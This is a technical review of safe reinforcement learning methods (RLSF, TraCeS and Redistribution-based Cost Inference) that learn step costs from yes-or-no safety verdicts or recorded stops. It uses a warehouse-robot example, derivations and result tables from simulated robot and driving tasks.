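Chirra and colleagues used verdicts on whole runs of 500 or 1,000 steps for the tasks that limit a robot's position or speed. They used verdicts on single steps for driving and for the Goal and Push tasks, where a robot has to avoid obstacles. Contact with an obstacle is brief, so a verdict on a long segment gives little information about which step caused it. In the driving tasks, an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been unsafe. When each step gets its own verdict, no labels are inherited, so the tasks with the most complicated hazards don't test how RLSF handles delayed verdicts.

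### Which runs the evaluator sees

RLSF shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough new states. To decide whether a state is new, it multiplies the state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, which form a code. Similar states usually get the same code, and a state is new if its code has not yet appeared in the feedback. Fewer runs qualify as training goes on, so the evaluator labels fewer of them without a preset schedule. In one comparison, this worked better than choosing runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, with about 2,000 runs labelled in each case.

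A familiar state can still have the wrong cost. Suppose the first unbraked run the evaluator sees ends in a collision, so not braking is labelled "unsafe". A later unbraked run may arrive safely without passing through any new state, because the robot has already reached the same destination by the long way. RLSF would not show that run to the evaluator, so the label would stay wrong. This is less likely in continuous simulations, where runs rarely repeat exactly, and RLSF can make the codes finer so that more states count as new.

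Mistakes can also persist because the policy avoids regions whose cost RLSF overestimates, so it never collects the feedback that would correct them. The policy does enter regions whose cost RLSF underestimates, and the evaluator then reports the violations. Chirra and colleagues found that policies became too cautious when they kept only about the last two rounds of feedback, and suggest this difference as one reason. Forgetting older labels may also have contributed.

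### Results

The comparison below is with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that trains on new runs and penalizes cost. Here it was given the true costs. RLSF also uses PPO-Lagrangian to train its policies. The violation figure is the share of steps with a violation for tasks with a budget of zero, and the cost per run for other tasks.

| Task | Verdict on | Runs labelled | Reward: RLSF / known cost | Violations: RLSF / known cost |
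|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | Whole run | 890 | 36.4 / 45.3 | 1.9% / 0.4% |
| Car Circle | Whole run | 1,063 | 9.4 / 14.3 | 0.5% / 0.8% |
| HalfCheetah | Whole run | 4,113 | 2,113 / 2,787 | 0.06% / 0.42% |
| Walker2d | Whole run | 4,170 | 2,783 / 2,947 | 0.05% / 0.16% |
| Point Goal | Each step | 7,892 | 24.7 / 26.2 | 35.1 / 34.2 (budget 40) |
| Car Goal | Each step | 3,867 | 24.3 / 27.4 | 41.3 / 41.7 (budget 40) |
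| Point Push | Each step | 6,409 | 2.7 / 6.0 | 30.5 / 26.1 (budget 35) |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLSF because its figures are averages over six training runs, while the known-cost figures come from the best one. The whole-run results are impressive for such sparse labels. On Walker2d, about 4,000 yes-or-no answers were enough to reach 94% of the reward with almost no violations. But on Point Circle, the robot still spent nine or ten of its 500 steps outside the permitted area, when the budget allowed none.

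Labelling single steps takes far more work. On Point Goal, 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps require nearly 8 million verdicts. A script with access to the true cost supplied them, as it did for every task. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback would be noisier and that they did not test it.

The driving experiments covered a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking into oncoming traffic. The cost penalised leaving the road, driving backwards, speeding and getting too close to other vehicles. RLSF's violation rates were similar to those of the method that was given this cost, and much lower than those of a policy trained only for reward. RLSF used about 2,900 to 6,200 labelled runs per scenario, again with a verdict on every step.

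The learned cost also worked for a different robot. Chirra and colleagues learned it with Point, a simple robot that moves and turns, using only its sensor readings of the surroundings, and then used it unchanged to train Doggo, a four-legged robot. On the Circle task, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 with 0.18% violations, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% when trained on the true cost. On Goal, it earned 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 at 40.9. A cost that marks only the harmful event is well suited to such transfer because a collision is bad for any robot. The risk of not braking depends on the robot's weight and speed, so each robot's critic has to learn that risk anew.

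### Whole-run verdicts on harder tasks

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) ran the original RLSF code on obstacle tasks, using verdicts on whole runs.

| Task | Budget | Learned cost | True cost | Reward | Reward with known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 89.5 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Push | 35 | 80.5 | 20.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
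| Button | 40 | 78.0 | 4.3 | −2.0 | 9.0 |

The policies were safe but achieved little. On Goal, the learned cost was eleven times the true cost, so the policy seemed to be far over budget when it was using less than half. This error was hard to detect from the classifier's accuracy, since the classifier still labeled 83% of whole Goal runs correctly. Li and colleagues also found RLSF too cautious in two driving tasks.

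Their labels seem to follow a different rule from the one RLSF assumes. A run counted as unsafe only if its total cost exceeded the budget, so a Goal run with 15 collisions would have counted as safe. This mismatch may explain part of the error. But Chirra and colleagues predicted an error in this direction for long segments, and they saw the same overestimation when they lengthened the segments in their own Point Goal experiments.

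### What a fixed log would take away

RLSF gathers feedback during training from runs of the policy it is currently improving, rather than from an offline dataset. The violations it learns from therefore really happen, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with patients or on public roads.

The classifier could be trained on a fixed log, and an offline method such as CPQ could then use the learned costs. Novelty could still help decide which recorded runs to label. But nobody could label the new policy's own behaviour, so costs that are too low would go uncorrected before deployment. When RLSF sets a cost too low during training, the policy runs into the danger, the evaluator reports it, and RLSF corrects the cost. With a fixed log, the policy may favour the same dangerous actions without producing any new feedback. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover actions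 missing from the feedback. If the robot had never crossed the warehouse in reverse, the classifier could classify that as safe without any evidence.

Li and colleagues partly test this with their method, which learns costs from comparisons between runs as well as from safety labels. When they trained the cost model only on labels collected beforehand, the policy's true cost on Goal was 22.7, slightly over the budget of 20. Adding 2,000 labels gathered during training lowered it to 18.5. On Push, the extra labels lowered the cost from 37.5 to 34.9, just under the budget of 35. Both versions still trained the policy itself on new runs, so a fully offline agent would probably lose more.

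## Locating the violation from yes-or-no labels: TraCeS

RLSF requires the cost budget in advance and classes every step as safe or unsafe independently of earlier steps. Sometimes the budget is unknown and a step can't be judged without its context. Briefly leaving a lane at low speed to avoid a pothole is good driving, while the same move at high speed on a clear road is dangerous, and few passengers could say how many seconds outside the lane are too many. In TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, an evaluator says only whether a run has been acceptable so far. The method learns a cost for every step from these answers, without being given the true cost or the budget.

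Low and Kumar, who also co-wrote TraCeS, studied constraints that depend on a run's history in an earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024). In one task, a simulated walker had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit. In another, a robot could spend at most 15% of the past 20 steps outside its permitted zone. No single state shows whether the agent has broken such a rule, so they trained a network with a memory to score each step given the steps before it, using about 400,000 labelled runs per task. TraCeS builds on this design but needs far fewer labels.

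### Once violated, always violated

The evaluator labels prefixes, each of which is the part of a run from its start to some step. TraCeS assumes that violations are irreversible, so if a prefix is unacceptable, every longer prefix of the same run is unacceptable too. Crashing and exceeding a total budget both fit this assumption. The assumption fails if an evaluator rejects a car's first 20 steps because it drifted out of its lane but accepts the first 40 because it came back.

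If violations are irreversible, the probability that a run is still free of them can only fall as the run goes on. TraCeS writes this probability as a product with one factor per step:

$$\hat p_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t} f_k,\qquad 0\le f_k\le 1 .$$

Each factor is the ratio of the probability after a step to the probability before it. If the estimate is 0.9 before a step and 0.45 after it, the step's factor is 0.5. A factor of 1 means the step added no evidence of a violation, even if the run already looked unsafe. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as death, uses the same kind of product. For example, *TV-SurvCaus* (2025) calculates the chance of surviving several intervals by subtracting the risk in each interval from one and multiplying the results.

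RLSF also starts from a product, but Chirra and colleagues replaced the resulting cross-entropy loss because its training signal vanished or exploded in long segments. TraCeS keeps that loss. To make this workable, it adds the logarithms of the factors, which avoids multiplying many small numbers, and trains on short prefixes as well as long ones. It also keeps each logarithm at or above −7, so a single step can reduce the probability by a factor of at most about 1,100.

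The estimator is a small recurrent network. At each step it combines the new state and action with a summary of the run so far, and a second network compares the old and new summaries to produce the factor. The output is a distribution whose spread measures uncertainty. TraCeS selects for labeling the runs whose total predicted cost is most uncertain relative to its average.

### Where the blame falls in the warehouse

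Suppose the evaluator labels each of the warehouse robot's runs once, at the end. In 21 runs, the robot took the shortcut, did not brake and arrived safely. The product of the factors in each of these runs must be 1 to fit the label. No factor can exceed 1, so every factor must be 1, including those for taking the shortcut and for not braking.

The 19 unbraked runs that ended in a collision have the same record up to that point, so the estimator has to give their early steps the same factors. Only the collision at step 4 distinguishes them, so its factor falls to the minimum, about 0.0009. TraCeS uses the negative logarithm of the factor as its surrogate cost, which makes the costs in the bad run 0, 0, 0, 7. The cost critic still has to propagate that 7 back to the decision not to brake.

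RLSF also assigned the cost to the collision, but it would have penalised every failure to brake if there had been two more collisions among the unbraked runs. With TraCeS, the best fit gives not braking a factor of 1 however many unbraked runs end in collisions, as long as some end safely and the log records the collisions.

The result changes if the log leaves out the collision itself, for example because someone finds the damage only after the run. The estimator can then do no better than match the frequencies, with a final probability of 0.525 for unbraked shortcut runs and 0.9 for braked ones. The surrogate costs of those runs, 0.64 and 0.105, are now assigned to the robot's choices, but the labels don't determine how to divide them between the shortcut and the braking choice. The shortcut's own factor could be anything from 0.9 to 1, with the braking choice accounting for the rest.

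### Turning the product into a budget

The user of TraCeS chooses a required acceptance rate $d$, such as 90%. If the estimator is accurate, the policy should satisfy $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat p]\ge d$, where $\hat p$ is the final probability for a whole run. A CMDP, however, needs a sum of costs over steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. Jensen's inequality says which is larger:

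$$\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat p]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\hat p]=-\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big],\qquad \tilde c_t=-\log f_t .$$

TraCeS requires the smaller quantity to be at least $\log d$, which guarantees that the larger one is too. This gives an ordinary CMDP constraint,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big]\le-\log d ,$$

with a budget of 0.105 for an acceptance rate of 90%. Any method for CMDPs can then train the policy, and Low and colleagues use PPO-Lagrangian. Both the policy and the cost critic receive the estimator's summary of the run as an extra input, because the surrogate cost of a step can depend on what happened earlier.

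The constraint can be much stricter than the user intended. When the log shows collisions, each colliding run has a surrogate cost of 7 and every other run has a cost of 0. If a share $q$ of runs collide, the constraint is

$$7q\le0.105,\quad\text{so}\quad q\le1.5\%.$$

A user who would accept 10% collisions gets a limit of 1.5%. The warehouse robot can't meet that limit, since even the long way has a 4% collision rate. The Lagrange multiplier would keep rising until the robot always took the long way, although always braking on the shortcut would have met the user's 10% limit.

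The limit of −7 on the logarithm, introduced for numerical stability, therefore also affects how much risk the constraint allows. With a limit of −10, the constraint would permit a collision rate of about 1.1%. Low and colleagues tried both limits on four tasks and found no consistent difference, perhaps because real estimators are seldom certain enough to reach them. If the estimator gave rejected runs a probability of 0.05 and accepted runs a probability of 1, the constraint would permit violations in 3.5% of runs.

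When the log omits the collision, however, every braked shortcut run has a surrogate cost of 0.105. A robot that always brakes then just meets the budget, and its collision rate is the full 10%. Jensen's inequality holds with equality here because all the runs have the same predicted probability.

Low and colleagues prove that the gap between the two sides is at most $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)/(2\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the lowest probability the estimator can give a run. They expect the gap to shrink as the estimator becomes more stable. But an accurate estimator gives acceptable runs a probability near 1 and unacceptable ones a probability near 0, so the variance stays large until nearly all of the policy's runs are of one kind. The bound, which they describe as a worst-case diagnostic, is also very loose. For a 10% collision rate and a lowest probability of $e^{-7}$, it is about 54,000,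 while the actual gap is 0.6.

Some of the strictness may be useful. Low and Kumar compared their 2024 method with a version that adjusted the multiplier using the original constraint instead of the Jensen bound. That version missed the target of 90% safe runs on every task. They conclude that this version set the multiplier too low, but the bound's extra safety margin may also have helped.

Small errors on safe runs can also use up the budget. In a run of 1,000 steps, a factor of 0.9999 at every step gives a total surrogate cost of 0.1, which is 95% of what a 90% acceptance rate allows.

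### Why the labels fit many costs and budgets

A more obvious approach would be to learn the cost of each step and the budget directly. Low and colleagues built such a method for comparison, the cost-threshold baseline. It predicts that a run is acceptable with probability

$$\sigma\Big(\hat b-\sum_t\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

where $\hat b$ is the learned budget, $\hat c$ the learned cost, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. Adding 10 to the budget and 10 to the total cost of every run leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the labels can't distinguish the two versions. Low and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the baseline's erratic results.

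That ambiguity would not harm an exact optimiser, because both sides of the constraint move by the same amount. Raising the costs of only the unacceptable runs is more serious. Suppose the budget is 25, acceptable runs have a total cost of 10, and unacceptable runs have a total cost of 30. A second cost function gives the unacceptable runs a total cost of 100 instead. Both functions fit every label. But if 20% of a policy's runs are unacceptable, its average cost is 14 under the first function, which meets the budget, and 28 under the second, which exceeds it.

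More labels of the same kind would not resolve this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) describes the same problem for rewards, where several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well.

Li and colleagues set the learned budget to zero, which fixes the position of the threshold but not the costs of the runs beyond it. They argue that standard models trained on comparisons tend to underestimate the costs of rare, very costly runs, so they add a margin that pushes the learned cost of unsafe runs further above the threshold. On Safety Gymnasium's Goal task, with a budget of 20, a standard model led to a true cost of 27.0, while their method, which includes the margin, stayed within the budget. Too large a margin made the policy overcautious, so they adjust the margin during training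 until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share in new labels.

TraCeS avoids the problem by limiting how often runs are unacceptable, which yes-or-no labels can show. But these labels do not distinguish a run just over the threshold from a catastrophic one. Low and colleagues caution that the learned costs are a signal for control and do not recover the hidden costs.

### Results on 12 tasks

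Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with runs of 100 to 1,000 steps. In the Circle tasks, a robot has to circle an area without straying outside its boundaries for too long. In the Run tasks, a robot moves down an avenue between safety boundaries. The four walking robots have a speed limit. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and a run is acceptable if its total cost is at most 25. TraCeS did not receive the costs or the threshold. A script labelled the selected runs every 20 steps, or every 5 steps in the Run tasks.

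The table gives the results for TraCeS, RLSF and the cost-threshold baseline, in that order. RLSF had access to the threshold, but its code did not support the Run tasks.

| Task | Steps per run | True cost (limit 25) | Reward | Runs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 500 | 16.2 / 1.6 / 25.3 | 43.2 / 41.9 / 40.2 | 5,830 / 3,244 / 12,000 |
| PointCircle2 | 500 | 19.8 / 2.6 / 22.7 | 41.1 / 39.9 / 40.2 | 5,465 / 3,422 / 12,000 |
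| CarCircle1 | 500 | 11.3 / 33.8 / 28.2 | 17.4 / 14.3 / 18.0 | 4,005 / 7,479 / 12,000 |
| CarCircle2 | 500 | 11.9 / 20.2 / 44.0 | 15.2 / 13.7 / 15.3 | 4,341 / 7,601 / 12,000 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 19.5 / 5.8 / 20.3 | 2,885 / 2,221 / 3,097 | 4,657 / 9,036 / 6,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 22.4 / 0.5 / 99.7 | 2,373 / 2,469 / 2,624 | 2,749 / 4,349 / 6,000 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 17.1 / 20.4 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 1,578 / 1,620 | 2,993 / 6,690 / 6,000 |
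| Walker2d | 1,000 | 24.1 / 0.3 / 16.7 | 2,211 / 2,798 / 2,491 | 5,735 / 15,227 / 6,000 |
| AntRun | 200 | 21.4 / – / 33.3 | 591 / – / 655 | 6,521 / – / 6,000 |
| BallRun | 100 | 24.7 / – / 35.3 | 457 / – / 486 | 2,627 / – / 6,000 |
| CarRun | 200 | 23.3 / – / 13.3 | 568 / – / 569 | 8,832 / – / 6,000 |
| DroneRun | 200 | 13.6 / – / 18.1 | 440 / – / 446 | 3,494 / – / 6,000 |

TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks, while the baseline did so on only five. Even PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true costs and threshold, exceeded the limit on five tasks, though it did so by only 0.4 on AntRun. RLSF was within the limit on seven of its eight tasks, often far below it. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of those eight tasks and needed fewer labelled runs on six. The labels may have put RLSF at a disadvantage here too, because a prefix counted as unsafe only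 when its total cost passed 25.

TraCeS also adapted to a different hidden threshold, learning from the labels alone how much more cost its policies could incur. When Low and colleagues generated the labels with a threshold of 50, its average costs on four tasks were between 38.9 and 49.9.

These averages do not show whether TraCeS met its constraint of an acceptance rate of at least 90%. An average cost of 24.1 could occur whether nearly every run was acceptable or many were slightly over the limit and the rest well under it. In 2024, Low and Kumar reported the share of safe runs, but the TraCeS results for these 12 tasks give only average costs.

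### The crossing point and its origin

Low and colleagues compared TraCeS's surrogate costs with the hidden true costs to see which steps it attributes violations to. The surrogate cost typically peaked near the step where the total true cost crossed 25. Steps with no true cost had a lower surrogate cost than the average for their run.

The reasoning about the shortcut explains the peak. A run with 25 unsafe steps is acceptable, so in a perfect fit all of its factors are 1. If another run is identical up to that point and then has one more unsafe step, only that 26th step can account for the rejection. If a robot drives out of its permitted area and stays there, it decides to leave at least 25 steps before the 26th unsafe step. The surrogate cost therefore locates the violation, but the critic has to trace it back to the decision that led to it.

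Frequent labels locate a violation more precisely, but they also prevent the model from attributing it to steps the evaluator has already accepted. If the evaluator accepts the first 20 steps of a run and rejects the first 40, a model that fits these labels perfectly gives each of the first 20 steps a factor of 1. With only a label at the end, the model could attribute the violation to an early step if that step never occurred in an acceptable run. This could help the policy avoid the danger sooner, or it could penalise a harmless step that happened to precede the violation.

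The evaluator provides more information than the number of labelled runs suggests. A run of 1,000 steps with a label every 20 steps has 50 labels. Because violations are irreversible, a person could supply all 50 by naming the first unacceptable checkpoint, if there is one. But that one answer locates any violation to within 20 steps, which is much more informative than a single verdict on the run.

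### Fewer, sparser and noisier labels

With only 1,000 labelled runs per task, TraCeS still kept the average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks, while the baseline did so on two. The reward fell on most tasks, for example from 2,211 to 1,657 on Walker2d. Choosing the runs at random instead of by uncertainty raised the cost above the limit only on Hopper and BallRun.

Low and colleagues then spaced the labels further apart. The table shows the average true cost with 1,000 labelled runs, or 5,000 in the last row.

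| Labels | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 steps | 16.3 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 22.6 |
| Every 40 steps | 14.3 | 28.3 | 24.5 | 29.6 |
| Every 100 steps | 14.0 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 28.0 |
| End of run only | 16.6 | 50.8 | – | – |

Wider spacing did no harm on Ant, where the reward rose from 2,522 to 2,803. On Walker2d, it raised the cost above the limit and lowered the reward. Low and colleagues suggest that good walking on this task takes the robot close to the speed limit, so small errors in the learned cost matter more.

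With labels only at the end, HalfCheetah's cost of 50.8 had a standard deviation of 51.6 across training runs, so the outcome depended heavily on chance. AntRun was slightly over the limit at 26.6, and CarRun was well within it at 6.2. A single label at the end can therefore be enough, but we can't reliably predict when from these four tasks.

Low and colleagues flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to test the effect of labeling errors. They describe TraCeS as robust to up to 10% noise, but Hopper's average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 at 5% and to 49.0 at 20%. On AntRun, the cost stayed near the limit, but the reward fell from 494 to 310 at 20% noise.

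The surrogate budget may be one reason for the lost reward. If 10% of labels are wrong, the best possible prediction for an acceptable run is 0.9, which has a surrogate cost of 0.105. Even a policy that produced only acceptable runs would then use the entire budget. At 20% noise, its surrogate cost would be 0.22, twice the budget, so no policy could satisfy the constraint and the multiplier would keep rising. A user who knew the error rate could compensate by lowering the required acceptance rate, but in tests without noise, lowering it from 90% to 50% raised the average cost above 25 on all four tasks.

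In a small study, a person provided the labels instead of the script. The simulated HalfCheetah had to stay upright for 150 steps, with no other reward, and the annotator labelled 100 trajectories for each of three training runs. The annotator then judged ten new trajectories from each trained policy without knowing which method had produced them. The HalfCheetah stayed upright in 20 of 30 trajectories with TraCeS (66.7%), 15 with RLSF (50.0%) and 10 with the baseline (33.3%). The five-trajectory difference between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be due to chance, and all three rates are well below TraCeS's usual target of 90%.

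### Offline labels, online training

In an offline stage before policy training, the TraCeS estimator learns from recorded runs in the DSRL benchmark, where it classified 89% to 97% of held-out labels correctly. The policy then trains on new runs, totalling 10 million steps for the walking and Circle tasks, and the evaluator continues to label a selection of them. Users can skip the offline stage. In a test on four tasks without it, the average cost stayed below 25, but the rewards were lower on all four.

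The new runs matter more because the estimator has to judge behaviour that the old data may not contain. They also include real violations, and Low and colleagues state that TraCeS aims for eventual safety and does not prevent accidents during training. *From sparse feedback to sequential decision-making* (Low, 2025) describes a later method, RLUC, that learns such constraints off-policy, so it can reuse data from earlier policies.

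Gelo and colleagues say that TraCeS differs from their own method mainly because it needs new labels. Their method must get all its safety information from the recorded stops.

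## Spreading a stop signal over earlier steps: Redistribution-based Cost Inference

A recorded stop marks the step where a run became unsafe but assigns no cost to earlier decisions. Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), which Gelo and colleagues introduced in August 2026, turns each stop into a cost for every earlier step, using only a fixed log. It takes the conversion from RUDDER, an older method for delayed rewards.

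### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its idea with a watch repairer who must decide whether a brand is worth repairing. The repairer could average the final profit over many watches, but bad weather and other chance events during delivery make that average noisy. It is quicker to learn how much each event changes the expected profit and to record that change when the event happens.

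RUDDER does this with an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences. After every step, the network predicts the run's total reward from the steps so far. The new reward for a step is the change in that prediction. If a run can only succeed or fail, the prediction is a probability of success, and the new reward for each action is how much it raised or lowered that probability.

When the predictions are exact, the rewards after any step add up to zero on average, because the prediction already includes everything that can be known from the run so far. The agent can then compare actions by their average immediate reward, without passing value back through a long chain of backups. In one test, an agent made 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two determined whether it got a reward of 150 at the end. RUDDER solved the task in about 1,000 runs on average, while Q(λ), a standard method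 that relies on backups, needed about 187,000.

The gains were smaller on 52 Atari games, where RUDDER learned faster than the baseline in 32 and finished with a higher score in 29. In the game Hero, the network's errors created spurious rewards. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies the same idea to the reasoning steps of language models.

The results depend heavily on how well the network learns. In *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, Selvakumar (2026) trained RUDDER 20 times on a watch-repair task with a 50-step delay, and RUDDER needed between 1,603 and 10,936 runs of the task. An offline agent can't collect more runs if the network needs them.

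### From stops to costs

In RCI, a human or automated evaluator finds the first unsafe step, if any, in each recorded run. RCI then deletes everything after that step and gives the run a total cost $C$ of 1. Runs without an unsafe step get a total cost of 0.

A sequence model then learns to predict $C$. If $\hat C_t$ is its prediction after step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps, the new cost of that step is

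$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}+\delta_t,\qquad \hat C_0=0 .$$

The correction $\delta_t$ is zero except at the last step, where $\delta_T=C-\hat C_T$ makes up for any remaining error in the prediction.

Finally, RCI trains a policy on the log with the new costs. Gelo and colleagues use BCQ-Lagrangian. One of its networks generates actions similar to the recorded ones, which limits distribution shift, and a Lagrange multiplier penalizes their cost.

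### The warehouse robot

After the robot takes the shortcut, an accurate model of the log predicts a cost of 0.40, the collision rate across all shortcut runs. The prediction falls to 0.10 if the robot brakes and rises to 0.475 if it doesn't. It stays the same at step 3, and the outcome is known at step 4.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, no braking, collision | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.525 | 1 |
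| Shortcut, no braking, safe | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0 | −0.475 | 0 |
| Shortcut, braking, collision | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Shortcut, braking, safe | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Long way, collision | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Long way, safe | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |

A negative cost marks a step that lowers the risk of an unsafe outcome. Entering the shortcut has a cost of 0.40 because most robots in the log did not brake there. If a robot does brake, it removes 0.30 of that risk, so the braking step has a cost of −0.30. Arriving safely removes the rest. TraCeS cannot assign negative costs because its factors can only lower the probability that a run is still safe.

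Replacing the negative costs with zeros would make the totals wrong. A braked run that arrived safely would keep a cost of 0.40, and the average cost of always braking on the shortcut would rise from 0.10 to 0.49. This matters because the standard setting for offline safe learning, as Liu and colleagues define it, allows only costs of zero or more.

The new costs make the braking decision easier to learn. The difference between braking and not braking is still 0.375, but it now appears at step 2, so the critic doesn't have to propagate it back from step 4. The choice of route is harder to learn because, if the new policy always brakes, the critic still has to propagate the cost of −0.30 from step 2 to step 1. RCI's predictions always describe the behaviour policy, whereas RUDDER can update its predictions as the policy improves.

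### Why the feasible policies stay the same

In the sum of the new costs over a run, every prediction except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde c_t=(\hat C_1-0)+(\hat C_2-\hat C_1)+\dots+(\hat C_T-\hat C_{T-1})+(C-\hat C_T)=C .$$

This is a telescoping sum. The intermediate predictions cancel, the correction removes the last one, and only the run's original cost remains.

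Since the totals agree for every run, they also agree on average over the runs of any policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[C].$$

A policy therefore meets a budget $d$ under the new costs if and only if it does under the old ones. The rewards are also unchanged, so the best feasible policy is the same, and the Lagrangian is the same for every policy and every value of the multiplier.

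### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof does not require accurate predictions. A model that always predicts 1 would assign every robot a cost of 1 at the first step and subtract it on safe arrival. A model that confused braking with not braking would penalise the safer action and correct the total at the end. Both satisfy the guarantee. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a method that also satisfies it, which spreads the total evenly over all steps. This method would assign 0.25 to an uneventful step 3 and 0.25 to the collision. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors can put the cost on the wrong steps even though the totals remain correct.

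The proof also requires undiscounted sums. RUDDER assumes a discount factor of 1, but Gelo and colleagues define a run's total cost with a factor below 1 and then prove their result for an undiscounted sum. The table shows the expected cost of taking the shortcut, counted from step 1, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Behaviour on the shortcut | No discount | Discounted, original costs | Discounted, new costs |
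|---|---|---|---|
| As in the log | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Always brakes | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Never brakes | 0.475 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

With the original costs, the collision comes three steps after the choice of route, so discounting reduces its cost to $0.9^3$, or 73%, of its full value. The new costs assign most of the risk to step 1, where it isn't discounted. A robot that always takes the shortcut and always brakes stays within a budget of 0.10 under the original costs but exceeds it under the new ones.

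The change has some benefit, because redistribution can assign cost for the risk of a distant accident to earlier steps, where discounting shrinks it less. But discounting also shrinks the negative costs assigned later, when the risk falls, so a policy that enters a risky situation and then handles it well looks more dangerous than it is.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues discuss a related technique, look-back advice, which divides the earlier prediction by the discount factor to give $\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}/\gamma$. With the same correction at the end, the discounted sums match exactly, but late accidents again lose most of their weight.

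### Costs that depend on the past

A step's new cost depends on the previous prediction, which depends on earlier steps in the run, but the critic may receive only the current state. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an ideal redistribution generally breaks the Bellman equation's assumption that the expected reward depends only on the current state and action. Gelo and colleagues write the new cost as a function of state and action in their proof, although their formula uses the whole run so far.

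Suppose the robot's state at step 4 shows only whether it has arrived or collided. This is enough to determine the original costs, which are 0 for an arrival and 1 for a collision. After redistribution, a safe arrival has a cost of −0.04, −0.10 or −0.475, depending on how the robot got there. A critic given only this state learns an average cost of about −0.16 for the log's 78 safe runs and about 0.58 for the 22 collisions.

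When the critic passes these averages back, the braked shortcut gets an expected cost of 0.01 instead of 0.10. The long way gets −0.09, which is impossible for a collision risk. With a budget of 0.05, the robot would take the braked shortcut every time and collide in 10% of runs. With the original costs, the same critic would have estimated all the risks correctly.

The error should be smaller in Gelo and colleagues' driving task because the state includes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which capture most of what matters about the past. Giving the critic the sequence model's summary of the run, as TraCeS does, would reduce the error more generally.

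Gelo and colleagues also suggest that other constrained methods, such as CPQ, could replace BCQ-Lagrangian without modification. That is doubtful for CPQ, which compares the estimated cost of each action with the budget. At step 2, the expected cost still to come is 0.10 for braking and 0.475 for not braking. Redistribution changes these to −0.30 and 0.075. With a budget of 0.15, CPQ would allow only braking before redistribution but both actions afterward. The guarantee covers limits on a run's total cost, but CPQ applies its limit at every step.

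The published training rules are incomplete, even with BCQ-Lagrangian. They require a cost for the policy's next proposed action, but the log provides new costs only for actions that someone took. They also raise the multiplier when the average cost in a training batch exceeds the budget. If that average is taken directly from the log, it measures how unsafe the behaviour policy was, so the multiplier could keep rising no matter how safe the new policy became.

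### Predictions from unfinished runs

The robot's costs of 0.40 and 0.075 require accurate predictions after steps 1 and 2. Gelo and colleagues write that the model predicts from partial runs, but the loss they print is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[(\hat C_T-C)^2\big],$$

which scores only the prediction at the end. A model could minimise it by waiting for the collision and predicting 0 until then. The costs would be 0, 0, 0, 1, exactly as before redistribution.

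Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a version of this "explaining away": a late state contains enough information to predict the outcome, so the network ignores the earlier action that caused it. They counter it by feeding the network the differences between consecutive states, which makes it harder to read the whole history from the last one. They also add a loss for every partial run, which in their Atari experiments is

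$$\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat C_t-C)^2,$$

written here for costs. The prediction that minimises the squared error after a given beginning is the average outcome of all runs with that beginning. For the robot on the shortcut, this is 0.40.

Gelo and colleagues say they use RUDDER for this stage, so their code may well include the extra term. The costs they plot for three driving runs rise before the violation, which the loss printed in the paper would not ensure on its own.

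### Driving and reaching

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on two simulated tasks, with 5,000 recorded runs for each. In HighwayEnv, a car earns reward only for speed, and a step is unsafe if the car comes within 0.2 distance units of another vehicle. In Safe-FetchReach, a seven-joint robot arm must move its gripper to a target without entering a spherical hazard zone. The behaviour policies had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. In the main driving comparison, half of the runs came from such policies and half from random actions.

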